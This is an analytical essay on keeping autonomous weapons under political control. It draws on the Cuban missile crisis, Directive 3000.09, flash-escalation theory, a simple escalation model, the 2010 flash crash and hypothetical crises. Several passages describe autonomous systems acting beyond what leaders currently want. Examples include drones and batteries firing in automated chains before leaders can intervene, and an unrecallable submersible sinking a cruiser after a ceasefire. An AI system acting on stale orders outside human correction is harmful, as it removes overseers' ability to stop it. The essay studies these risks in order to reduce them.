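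Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, went to the Navy's command centre in the Pentagon to find out what would happen when a Soviet ship reached the blockade line. He asked Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, whether the American ships had Russian speakers on board and what they would do if a captain refused to stop. In the best-known account, which comes largely from McNamara's side, Anderson replied that the Navy had known how to run a blockade since the days of John Paul Jones, and pointed to the manual. McNamara answered that the purpose was to send Khrushchev a message, not to shoot Russians, and that nobody was to fire without his permission. Anderson suggested McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. Anderson later remembered the exchange as much friendlier.

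Both men had a point. The manual contained a sensible sequence (signal, warning shot, then a shot at the rudder), and a navy that improvised such things would be dangerous. But it described how to stop a ship, and Kennedy had not yet decided which ships he wanted to stop. On 25 October the Navy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through after it identified itself, although a commander who simply enforced the line would have stopped it. The following day an American party boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter. Kennedy deliberately chose a ship that carried Soviet cargo but did not belong to the Soviet Union, so that he could show the quarantine was real without confronting Khrushchev with the boarding of a Soviet vessel.

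The submarines were more dangerous. On the morning of 24 October, McNamara told Kennedy and his advisers about a new procedure in which destroyers would signal Soviet submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges too small to damage a hull. Washington sent the procedure to Moscow, but the submarine commanders apparently never received it.

On 27 October American destroyers found the submarine B-59 and began dropping practice charges and hand grenades. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was above 45 degrees, and the crew had no contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have broken out and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of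 staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced. Other Soviet submariners doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov said the worst moment came just after they surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over the submarine and fired nearby. How close Savitsky came to firing is uncertain, but in both accounts he might have mistaken American signals or harassment for an attack.

In the B-59 incident, the destroyer crews used a procedure that McNamara had explained to the president in person, so they were not ignoring their political leaders. The procedure still endangered the president's purpose because it worked only if the submarine's crew recognised the explosions as a signal, and nobody in the chain of command had made sure that they could.

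Other people put the outcome at risk while acting within their orders, or nearly so. On 26 October an American base in California fired an unarmed intercontinental missile over the Pacific because the test was scheduled and nobody had told the base to cancel it. Sagan uses this launch in his later book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to show how routines can continue through a crisis. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which Khrushchev had not wanted. Moscow had agreed that they could fire if American aircraft attacked. The officers could not reach their commanding general, took the flight as preparation for an attack, and stretched that permission to cover it.

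During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed on a Tuesday that if a missile site shot down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the site. When a site shot one down that Saturday, Kennedy decided to wait because he had new messages from Khrushchev and thought a deal was possible. If he had entered the rule into an autonomous weapon on Tuesday and had no way to contact it on Saturday, the weapon would have carried out a policy he no longer held.

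### Turning rules into settings

An officer who prepares an autonomous weapon has to express each political limit as something the weapon can measure or receive. Some limits translate fairly well.

| Political limit | Settings that carry part of it | What the settings miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from their border | Boundary coordinates and a safety margin | An attack outside the boundary that alarms the neighbour anyway |
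| Spare this target | Excluded classes, coordinates or individual ships | One ship among several that look alike |
| Stop by Friday | Expiry time | An agreement on Wednesday |
| Keep their losses small | Maximum number of attacks, for each weapon and for the group | Whether a ship has 20 people on board or 200 |
| Ask before attacking | Release code from a named headquarters | Any case in which the code cannot get through |
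| Respond to a hostile act | Detected launch, hit on the weapon or on a ship it guards | Whether anyone ordered the shot |
| Anticipate hostile intent | Speed, course, distance, targeting radar | Innocent reasons for the same behaviour |
| Do not humiliate them | No direct equivalent | What the other side would find humiliating |

The top half of the table is close to what some writers on meaningful human control call context control, which is control over the setting in which a weapon operates. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, this makes the weapon's behaviour more predictable. Under the same framework, operators and commanders should know the weapon, the situation on the ground and the other objects in the target area. It would be reasonable to add that they should know what the government is trying to negotiate.

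A boundary or a cap also helps only if the weapon reliably keeps to it. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which cites a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats removed from a draft UN text a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. They also removed a provision that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, which would have been a modest form of reserved release authority. States may still change the draft.

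Hostile intent is harder to translate into thresholds for a weapon than a hostile act because it concerns what somebody is about to do. Human watch officers also use speed, course and radar emissions, but they consider context as well, such as whether this pilot does the same thing every Thursday or whether there has been an accident nearby. An engineer can add some of that context. But once the thresholds are fixed, an opponent who works them out can stay just below them while preparing a real attack, or cross them on purpose to make the weapon fire first. Human crews also have habits an opponent can learn, but they can notice that someone is testing them.

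The last row is a different kind of problem because humiliation depends on what the opposing leaders and their public make of an event, which no sensor on a boat can observe. Planners can only choose proxies. To avoid humiliating an opponent, they might program the weapons to spare ships that turn back, stop after one sinking, and leave the flagship alone. Each of these rules is a guess about what the other side minds most, and planners have to make it before release. In 1962, Kennedy chose the *Marucla*, a chartered Lebanese freighter, from the ships that happened to be approaching. An engineer could write a rule afterwards that would select such a ship ahead of a Soviet tanker, but it is unlikely that anyone would have written it on the Monday.

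"Keep the war limited" is harder to turn into specific limits than an order not to cross a border, but easier than an order not to humiliate the enemy. Leaders can set limits on areas, target types and numbers, which would prevent many of the obvious ways of widening a war. But a set of limits can look complete when it isn't. A commander who receives six numbers may take them for everything the government wants, whereas he would know that he had to interpret a vague sentence.

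### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to keep to limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions", which is one of the few official attempts to tie such settings to somebody's purpose.

This wording dates from January 2023, the latest revision listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and it may change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and in early October the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

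That text doesn't list political guidance separately, but the guidance can still apply in two ways. The duty to follow the rules of engagement covers a political limit if someone has already made it one of those rules. Senior officials, including the under secretary of defence for policy, who is a political appointee, also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But they approve a type of weapon, often years before anyone knows which war it will be used in.

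The White House memorandum could lead to a rule that comes closer to setting political limits. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it describes accountability that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. None of this covers what an officer should do when the president's purpose and the commander's intent differ. The new directive could address this in a sentence, for example by requiring that settings also be consistent with current political guidance and that a named person confirm this before release.

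Political leaders also have to decide which software the directive covers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that programs which assign targets to many drones at once should count as autonomous weapons if they can choose and attack targets without an operator. Covering these programs would help enforce a cap on the whole group's attacks, because a program that directs all the drones could count the attacks as long as it stayed in contact with them.

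The revised American targeting doctrine, which NDTV describes from a Bloomberg report, says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A planner could follow good ethical guidelines and still damage negotiations by sinking the wrong frigate on the day of the talks.

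### When leaders control too much

If the political reasons for an order are lost as it passes down the chain of command, leaders might try to bypass the chain and control the weapons themselves. Many officers consider this more dangerous than losing the reasons. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that networks already let political leaders watch and direct fighting at the lowest level as it happens. Armies still teach mission command, but they have built systems that suit detailed control from a distant headquarters. A commander who can see and reach every unit may start dictating each unit's moves instead of guiding subordinates and letting them decide. If political leaders can direct combat from the capital, the operational level of command between them and the battlefield may disappear.

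Simonetti and Tripodi worry most about the loss of advice. A leader who can give orders directly to a unit may no longer consult the staff officers who would have pointed out problems with those orders. They even suggest that leaders may be drawn into preventive wars, "not because they must but because they can". They offer little evidence for this, and a government's willingness to go to war surely depends on more than its communications. The worry about advice has better historical support. Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets in North Vietnam over lunch on Tuesdays, and until late 1967 no military officer regularly attended.

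Autonomous weapons could make it easier for political leaders to put limits into military orders. A pilot or squadron commander can object to a foolish order, but a weapon will accept any value in the permitted range, so a minister who changes a boundary or a target list on a screen may meet no resistance. Each level of command that loses part of the political reason for an order also gives people with local knowledge a chance to catch a mistake.

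Military networks do not have to centralize control. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. CSIS credits Delta's success to the decision to give front-line users what they needed instead of helping a commander micromanage everyone. However, a president in a nuclear crisis will probably want more control than a brigade headquarters does on an ordinary day.

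The Cuban case partly supports both sides of this argument. McNamara was right to intervene, because Anderson could not have learned from the manual that Kennedy would prefer to board the *Marucla*. But top leaders also approved the practice depth charges, and they knew very little about life in a Soviet submarine with failing batteries. A sensible division would let political leaders settle questions that depend on what only they know, such as whether talks are under way and how much harm a mistaken attack would do, and leave navigation, sensors and the order of attack to people who understand them. B-59 did not fit neatly into this division, because seeing the danger required knowing both what Kennedy wanted from Khrushchev and what small explosions sound like from inside a hull.

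Relying on direct control also gives leaders less reason to think through a weapon's orders before release, since they expect to be able to adjust them at any moment. If the enemy then cuts the link, the weapon is left with incomplete instructions that the leaders had meant to finish later.

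## How could autonomous weapons escalate a crisis before leaders can stop it?

A cabinet that wants to change its weapons' orders during a crisis has to find out what has happened, decide what to do, and send the decision to the weapons. This takes minutes even when the communications link works. In flash escalation, or "flash war", automated systems act and react to each other faster than the cabinet can complete these steps.

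Suppose that A and B, the two states from the frigate example, are not yet at war. Each keeps a swarm of armed drones over the strait between them, with authority to defend themselves and one another. One afternoon the following happens:

1. At 14:00:00 one of B's drones turns, and the sun flashes on its wing. A's drones classify the flash as the flame of a rocket motor.
2. At 14:00:02 A's drones shoot at that drone and at the two nearest to it.
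3. At 14:00:05 B's drones, which really are under attack, shoot back. B's coastal battery, which takes its targets from them, launches missiles at the ship that released A's drones.
4. At 14:00:15 a battery on A's coast detects the launch and fires at B's battery.
5. At 14:07 A's head of government hears that B has fired on one of her ships. B's leader hears at about the same time that A's drones attacked his.

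*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) lists sun glint, sudden moves by the adversary and simple malfunctions among the false signs that could set off such a chain. After the mistaken first shots, every weapon in the example responded to a real attack, under self-defence rules its commander had approved. The commanders might approve each response again after reading the logs. But both governments wanted to avoid a war, and neither could intervene for seven minutes.

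A did not intend the first shots, so they count as accidental escalation. The replies are closer to inadvertent escalation, because they followed from orders that each side gave deliberately and considered defensive. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, warns that these categories overlap, so one chain of events can involve several. He also describes catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two states against each other. A third state could do this in the strait by faking the flash.

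### Runaway machines and hurried leaders

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, did much to spread the idea. In a 2016 report on operational risk and in his book *Army of None* (2018), he compared opposing weapons to trading algorithms, which can interact in ways their programmers did not expect.

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, argue that autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis between states before leaders can intervene. They imagine two swarms so close together that the software must dodge or counter-attack within a split second to avoid losing its swarm. Nobody could test this interaction beforehand, since the two sides' weapons would meet only in a real confrontation. A human operator could slow the escalation, but armed forces have a tactical reason to remove the operator, because a weapon that needs human approval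 may lose to one that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer therefore want states to ban autonomous weapons. They add that this kind of escalation requires both sides to have such weapons.

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk by the American political scientist, distinguishes the greater speed of autonomous weapons from the loss of human control over battlefield choices. Speed can cause escalation even where humans keep control. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe how a government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, authorise field commanders in advance to launch, or strike first. Leaders would take these steps deliberately, but under time pressure created by the weapons' speed. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*,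 adds that speed can also cause escalation because people under time pressure rely more on quick, intuitive judgment.

Johnson puts more weight on perception. He draws on the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to three causes: the confusion of war, offensive military doctrines, and the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make another feel less safe. A threatened state may respond aggressively, and its opponent may mistake the response for unprovoked hostility. Such spirals long predate AI, but Johnson claims that shorter decision times speed them up and leave fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

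The accounts imply different remedies. Requiring a human to approve every shot would probably have stopped the exchange over the strait at the glint, though A might have lost its drones if the attack had been real. The same rule would do little to help when a president expects to lose the war by evening.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes a route to escalation that doesn't depend on speed. Because autonomous weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, governments that have them may start more small conflicts, some of which could grow.

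### How much of the danger comes from speed?

A simple model helps here, though it is only an illustration and its numbers do not describe any real weapon. Each side answers an attack with one that is *k* times as large, after a delay *d*. Leaders need a time *T* to learn of the exchange and halt it. About *T*/*d* replies take place before they can act, and the last reply is

*k*^(*T*/*d*)

times the size of the first attack.

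Suppose leaders need 10 minutes to stop an exchange (*T*) and each reply is 20 per cent larger than the attack it answers (*k* = 1.2). If a reply takes five minutes, perhaps because officers discuss it, there is time for two, and the second is 1.44 times the size of the first attack. At ten seconds per reply, there is time for 60, and the last would be about 56,000 times the size of the first attack. No state has nearly that many weapons. If each side had a stock a thousand times the size of the first attack, one side would run out after about 32 replies, a little over five minutes into the exchange and almost five minutes before leaders could stop it.

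The table gives results for three values of *k*, as multiples of the first attack. The totals include the first attack.

| *k* | Last reply, 5-minute delay | Total, 5-minute delay | Last reply, 10-second delay | Total, 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.44 | Almost nothing | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 61 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 3.64 | About 56,000 | About 338,000 |

When *k* is 0.8, the exchange dies out at any speed, and the two sides' combined fire never exceeds five times that of the first attack. When *k* is 1, neither side escalates, but fast weapons still exchange 60 strikes before anyone can intervene. The danger of speed therefore depends on the rules of response.

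Keeping *k* below 1 is harder than it sounds, because a weapon's response depends on what its sensors detect. Suppose both sides program their weapons to reply with 90 per cent of what the enemy fired, but their sensors overcount incoming fire by a third. The real value of *k* is then 0.9 × 4/3, or 1.2. Both governments would think they had ordered restraint while seeing the other side escalate.

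The two sides may also use different multipliers, in which case the exchange grows if the product of the two is above 1. One side can therefore end the exchange alone by keeping its own multiplier low enough. If B replies at one and a half times the size of each attack and A replies at half, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out, though A takes the heavier losses.

The slower side also limits how fast the exchange can escalate. If A needs ten seconds to reply and B needs five minutes, fewer than four replies fit into ten minutes, and with *k* at 1.2 the last is at most about twice the size of the first attack. This fits Altmann and Sauer's view that the mechanism needs autonomous weapons on both sides. But the model assumes that A waits for each reply, and in a real war A might keep firing while B was still deciding.

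Altmann and Sauer recall how two booksellers' pricing algorithms drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in April 2011. Michael Eisen, a biologist who noticed the rising price, worked out that one seller always set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Undercutting a competitor by a fraction of a per cent looks harmless, but the product of the two rules was about 1.27, so the price rose by roughly 27 per cent in each round. The prices changed only about once a day, but they reached the millions because nobody looked at them for weeks, which made *T* in the model very long.

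### The crash of 6 May 2010

Flash war is usually compared to the 2010 "flash crash" in the American stock market. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes it as a trillion-dollar crash that lasted about 36 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission explained the events in a joint report that September.

Traders were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined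 holdings grew by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both use the crash to explain how automated weapons might escalate a conflict before humans could step in. The comparison illustrates the feedback loop well, since programs with fairly sensible rules produced a result that none of their owners wanted. The fund's algorithm also lacked a reason that a human seller would have had, which was concern about the price. It had no setting for that, just as the weapons over the strait had no setting for their governments' wish to avoid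 a war.

The comparison is much weaker for how each crisis ends. The five-second pause worked because the exchange could stop all trading in the contract at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that states have no higher authority that could do the same. If A alone paused its weapons for five seconds, B could attack them during the pause.

Falling prices also attract buyers, which tends to stop a crash, whereas a side that is losing drones has more reason to shoot. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

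### Five imagined crises

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, compares the risk from interacting weapons to that from trading algorithms that keep selling in response to each other's sales. In most of the five crises he imagines, speed plays only a small part.

The scenario closest to flash escalation begins in the South China Sea, when an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it. Both machines are destroyed, along with the records that might have shown why they acted as they did. Each government blames the other, and war follows. The United States sends out a few autonomous submersibles programmed to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet, and then each side wrecks much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles,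 which cannot receive the news, sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit that they can't call the others off, and China breaks off the talks.

The first shot was the only one in this war that came too fast for leaders to stop. The cruiser, like the frigate, was sunk under orders that were out of date. Leaders had two weeks to call off the attack on the cruiser, but they had no way to contact the weapon.

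In another of the crises, a Chinese drone harasses an American fighter that has four autonomous aircraft as escorts. One escort is too close to shoot safely, so it rams the drone. Leys thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. But they might send more patrols because no pilots are at risk, so he concludes that such crises could become more likely but less dangerous.

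Uncertainty about whether a weapon malfunctioned could even help leaders who want to calm a crisis. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border that shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians. Russia says the targeting software may have malfunctioned. The United States, which doesn't want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, could use the possible malfunction as a reason to respond with diplomacy. Leys argues that there is no one to retaliate against if no one is to blame, but accepts that a government might retaliate anyway to protect its credibility.

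His Korean scenario shows how a state might give up control on purpose. Robot sentries replace American soldiers on the border with North Korea, and South Korea begins to doubt that the United States would fight for it, since no Americans would die in the first attack. The United States could restore some confidence by programming the sentries to strike automatically and to cut their communication links when they do. But a glitch or a large North Korean exercise could then start a war.

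In the remaining case, stealthy autonomous aircraft make it easier for an American president to threaten air strikes against a dictatorship that is attacking refugees. The dictatorship has no comparable weapons, so a flash escalation is unlikely by Altmann and Sauer's reasoning. But the president may be more willing to intervene.

Leys calls such analysis educated guessing, and the scenarios don't show how probable any of these events are. But they suggest that leaders could lose control of autonomous weapons quite slowly.

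### Real incidents

A paper on The Forge, an Australian military education website, argues from real cases that automated and autonomous systems make escalation more likely. The most relevant case is an exchange between Israel and Iran on 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and then bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, so Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped after Russia intervened.

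In the model's terms, *k* was above 1 for several rounds, but people decided on each of Israel's replies and the exchange took hours, so Russia had time to step in. It would not have had time if each side had followed the same rules of response with delays of a few seconds.

Two other cases involve American surveillance drones. Iran shot one down in 2019, and a Russian fighter hit another over the Black Sea in 2023 while trying to dump fuel on it. The Forge attributes these incidents to moral hazard, meaning that commanders take greater risks when no one is aboard the other aircraft. This is plausible, but it relies on inferences about what Iranian and Russian commanders were thinking. After Trump called off the air strike in 2019, the United States used cyberattacks against Iranian radar and missile sites instead. The Forge counts this as escalation into another domain, but it also fits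 wargames the paper cites by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which players retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

The Forge also blames automation for the Vincennes disaster, saying the ship's Aegis combat system mistook the airliner for a fighter. But the Navy's investigators found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, and that crew members under stress had reported it descending. The Forge attributes some Azerbaijani strikes on civilian areas in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war to the narrow view from drone cameras and to operators with too much data to process. Both sides later struck population centres, but again people chose the targets.

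Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, comes closer to machine speed. The Forge cites reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender produced some 37,000 potential targets early in the Gaza war and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each. The Israeli army has disputed such descriptions. If they are accurate, a human approved every strike but had little time to think about it. Even so, Hamas had no similar system, so the two sides' machines could not escalate the fighting by reacting to each other.

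None of these cases is a flash escalation. Flash escalation between states is still a prediction, with no documented case in this literature. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no known accidental war in history, and Horowitz said in March 2026 that there was still too little evidence to measure how AI affects stability between nuclear powers.

### Reasons to doubt it

Orders to buy or sell shares cross a network in milliseconds, but ships and missiles have to travel. A ship moving at 30 knots covers five nautical miles in ten minutes, and a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to reach a target 300 kilometres away. These travel times are a good reason to doubt that a whole war could unfold in seconds. During the Cold War, similar delays helped officers catch false alarms. Altmann and Sauer note that ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to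 arrive and bombers took hours, which left people time to check the warnings.

However, a computer can respond to a launch long before anything lands. A's battery fired at B's after 15 seconds, when B's missiles were still in the air. Both sides can therefore fire a large part of their weapons within a minute, even if the missiles take half an hour to land. The flight time helps leaders only if they can still divert or destroy the missiles they have launched.

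Horowitz and colleagues give the extreme example of Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo project that would need about 57 hours to travel from the Barents Sea to New York at its reported top speed of 70 knots. If Russia could not recall it, the Russian and US governments would have to negotiate an end to the war with a nuclear weapon already on its way.

Another objection is that states have strong reasons to keep control. Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work, test them thoroughly, and distrust algorithms they can't fully validate. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Automation may even give leaders more time to consider a response if it detects a launch sooner.

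These arguments are most convincing for nuclear weapons, which are Horowitz's main subject and where a mistake would be catastrophic. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional forces. Competition also weakens the incentive to keep control. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, as saying in 2016 that the United States might have to reconsider its limits if it faced a rival more willing to delegate authority to machines. A state that tests its own weapons carefully still doesn't know how they will interact with an opponent's, so A's drones could pass all of A's tests and still end up in a runaway exchange with B's.

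Few wars have begun because one side expected an imminent attack and struck first, which is also somewhat reassuring. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such wars among the 67 fought between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders who fear an attack usually still hold back, partly because starting the war would hurt them politically.

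Reiter's finding is about what leaders do when the decision is theirs, so it is relevant at 14:07, when both leaders know about the fighting and have to choose whether to continue. It doesn't show whether two swarms would start shooting. Most leaders in the past would probably have looked for a way out, but it would be harder to find one with a ship burning and sailors dead than after a false alarm.

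### Where seconds matter

Limits on physical speed largely don't apply to cyber operations, because only data has to travel. In 2016 Work said the United States would delegate authority to machines in cyber and electronic warfare, where events move faster than people can react. Horowitz and colleagues worry that an autonomous cyber tool could accidentally enter an opponent's strategic military networks during a crisis, and that the opponent might take this for preparation for a nuclear strike. But a serious cyberattack on a well-defended network usually needs weeks or months of preparation, so an automated reply could do great damage only if someone had already gained access. Some of the damage would also be reversible.

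Armed forces have most clearly accepted machine speed in short-range air defence. Leys describes the Phalanx, a gun that American warships use as a last defence against missiles. Crews can set it to fire automatically because they could lose the ship while waiting for a human to approve each shot. A gun that only destroys incoming missiles does not attack the other side, so in the model its *k* is zero and the exchange stops there. The main danger is that it hits the wrong target. Leys mentions the American Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, with crews trained to trust the software. Altmann and Sauer note that some defensive systems can also automatically fire at the source of an attack. The exchange can then continue, because the other side can respond to that fire.

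Land borders could present a similar problem. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of automated border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another. These systems would already be within range of each other, so travel time would add very little delay.

Drone swarms are the most worrying of these settings because they combine short distances with weapons that can attack. They also make it harder to justify rules that limit a response, because if a swarm is likely to lose most of its drones in the first few seconds of a fight, its owner gains little by programming it to hold half of them back. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, expects such use-them-or-lose-them situations to become more common between nuclear powers.

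Small drones can't do much damage by themselves. Altmann and Sauer estimate that the smallest could carry a few hundred grams at most, and a swarm can't keep fighting once it has used up its drones, regardless of its rules. In the strait, the danger grew when B's coastal battery accepted targets from the drones and launched without human approval. If an officer had needed to approve that launch, A and B might have lost some drones and argued about who was at fault.

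## How do adversaries read what an autonomous weapon does?

When A's drones open fire over the strait, B's leader has to work out whether A has started a war, fired a warning or lost control of its software. He would respond to each differently, but his radar operators see the same thing in all three cases.

Governments have always had to interpret each other's use of force, and they sometimes use limited force mainly to send the other side a signal. An autonomous weapon makes that signal harder to interpret, because a person may not have decided to fire the particular shot.

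### Bargaining without talking

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies who cannot or will not negotiate openly can still bargain tacitly, by watching what the other side does and what it leaves alone. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb China, the Chinese air force did not attack American bases in Japan, and nobody used nuclear weapons, although no treaty set these limits. Schelling thought such limits hold when they are conspicuous, like a river or a whole class of weapons, because both sides can recognize them without discussion. A limit such as "somewhat less bombing" would not work this way, because the two sides would measure it differently.

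*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) draws on two more of Schelling's ideas. The first is that a state escalates when it crosses a threshold into a new kind of activity, rather than doing more of the same. The second is that retaliation works best when it is proportionate and clearly connected to the act it answers, so that the opponent can see its purpose.

All of this depends on adversaries inferring a decision from an act. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A's government wants restraint. One of B's ships then passes one of A's, which holds its fire. B believes a captain in touch with his capital would hold fire 90 per cent of the time if his government wanted restraint, and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. B should now be 90 per cent confident that A's government wants restraint.

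Replace the captain with an autonomous boat, and let *q* be the chance that A's current policy determined what the boat did. Otherwise, let the boat hold fire half the time for unrelated reasons, such as a missed detection or an empty magazine. By Bayes' rule, B's confidence that A wants restraint is then

0.5 + 0.4*q*.

If *q* is 1, this gives the same 90 per cent as before. If *q* is a half, B reaches 70 per cent, and if *q* is zero, B learns nothing.

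So the tracking condition matters to A's enemies as well as to A. An act is evidence of a government's decision only to the extent that a different decision would have produced a different act. But the *q* in the formula is B's estimate, and B cannot inspect A's software. A's boats might follow their government's policy perfectly, and B might still not infer that policy from their actions because it assumes they don't follow it.

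### The aircraft that Iran spared

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called this a clear message to the United States. Another Guards general said that an American aircraft carrying about 35 people had been patrolling close to the drone, and that his forces could have hit the patrol aircraft too but chose not to.

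President Trump said the same day that he found it hard to believe the attack was intentional, and suggested that some Iranian officer had been "loose and stupid". Lin-Greenberg quotes him as saying, "We had nobody in the drone." Trump added that a crew would have made a big difference. That evening he called off the retaliatory air strike. Two days later he said Iran had been wise not to attack the crewed aircraft.

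Each side gave the account that suited it, and nobody outside Iran can check how close its officers came to firing at the second aircraft. Still, the exchange worked much as Schelling described. Iran destroyed one aircraft and left the other alone, and the difference between them was easy to see. The Americans could treat this as a choice because they believed Iranian officers had the authority and the time to make it.

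If an autonomous battery had fired, the patrol aircraft's survival would have been weaker evidence that Iran chose to spare it. Somebody might have programmed the battery beforehand to spare crewed aircraft, which would have been a deliberate political decision. But the battery might equally have failed to detect the patrol aircraft in the drone's radar shadow, or failed to match it to anything on its target list. Iran could have explained the settings afterwards, but the United States would have had only Iran's word for them.

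Attacks raise the same problem. The simplest question about an attack is whether the other side meant it. With human crews the answer is usually yes or no, even if a rogue officer complicates it. There is no yes-or-no answer for the sinking of the frigate off the island, because A's commander had approved attacks of that kind but A's head of government had since forbidden this one.

Sailors also interpret each other's actions through shared customs, which assume that ships have crews. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, convened a wargame on what this means for uncrewed vessels. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site that reported on the game, existing agreements either call for precautions such as round-the-clock lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel can't post, or cover only crewed ships and aircraft. If a crewed warship cuts across another's bow, the other captain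 knows which rule it has broken and can guess that somebody wanted to make a point. If an uncrewed vessel does the same, the captain has much less basis for interpreting it.

Leaders may not know whether the drone that attacked them was remotely piloted or autonomous. The two can be the same aircraft with different software, and the wreckage may not show which was used. The attacking state can claim that a pilot was in control if it wants credit for the decision, or deny it if it wants to avoid blame.

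### "It was a malfunction"

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later India expressed regret and said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan called the explanation inadequate and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. In August India dismissed three air force officers, now blaming the launch on their departure from procedure.

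Both governments had nuclear weapons and neither wanted a war, so the explanation only had to be good enough for Pakistan to act on. In Leys's hypothetical case of the Turkish jet, Washington likewise had an excuse for diplomacy because Russia's software might have failed. A government can accept such an account in public without believing it in private, because the alternative is worse.

The Chinese government drew the opposite conclusion in May 1999, when American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that its planners had relied on bad maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Beijing rejected this explanation, and many people in China found it absurd that a country able to put several guided bombs into one building could have misidentified it. Adversaries could also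 refuse to believe that an autonomous weapon had made an error, especially if its owner had spent years assuring everyone that it was reliable.

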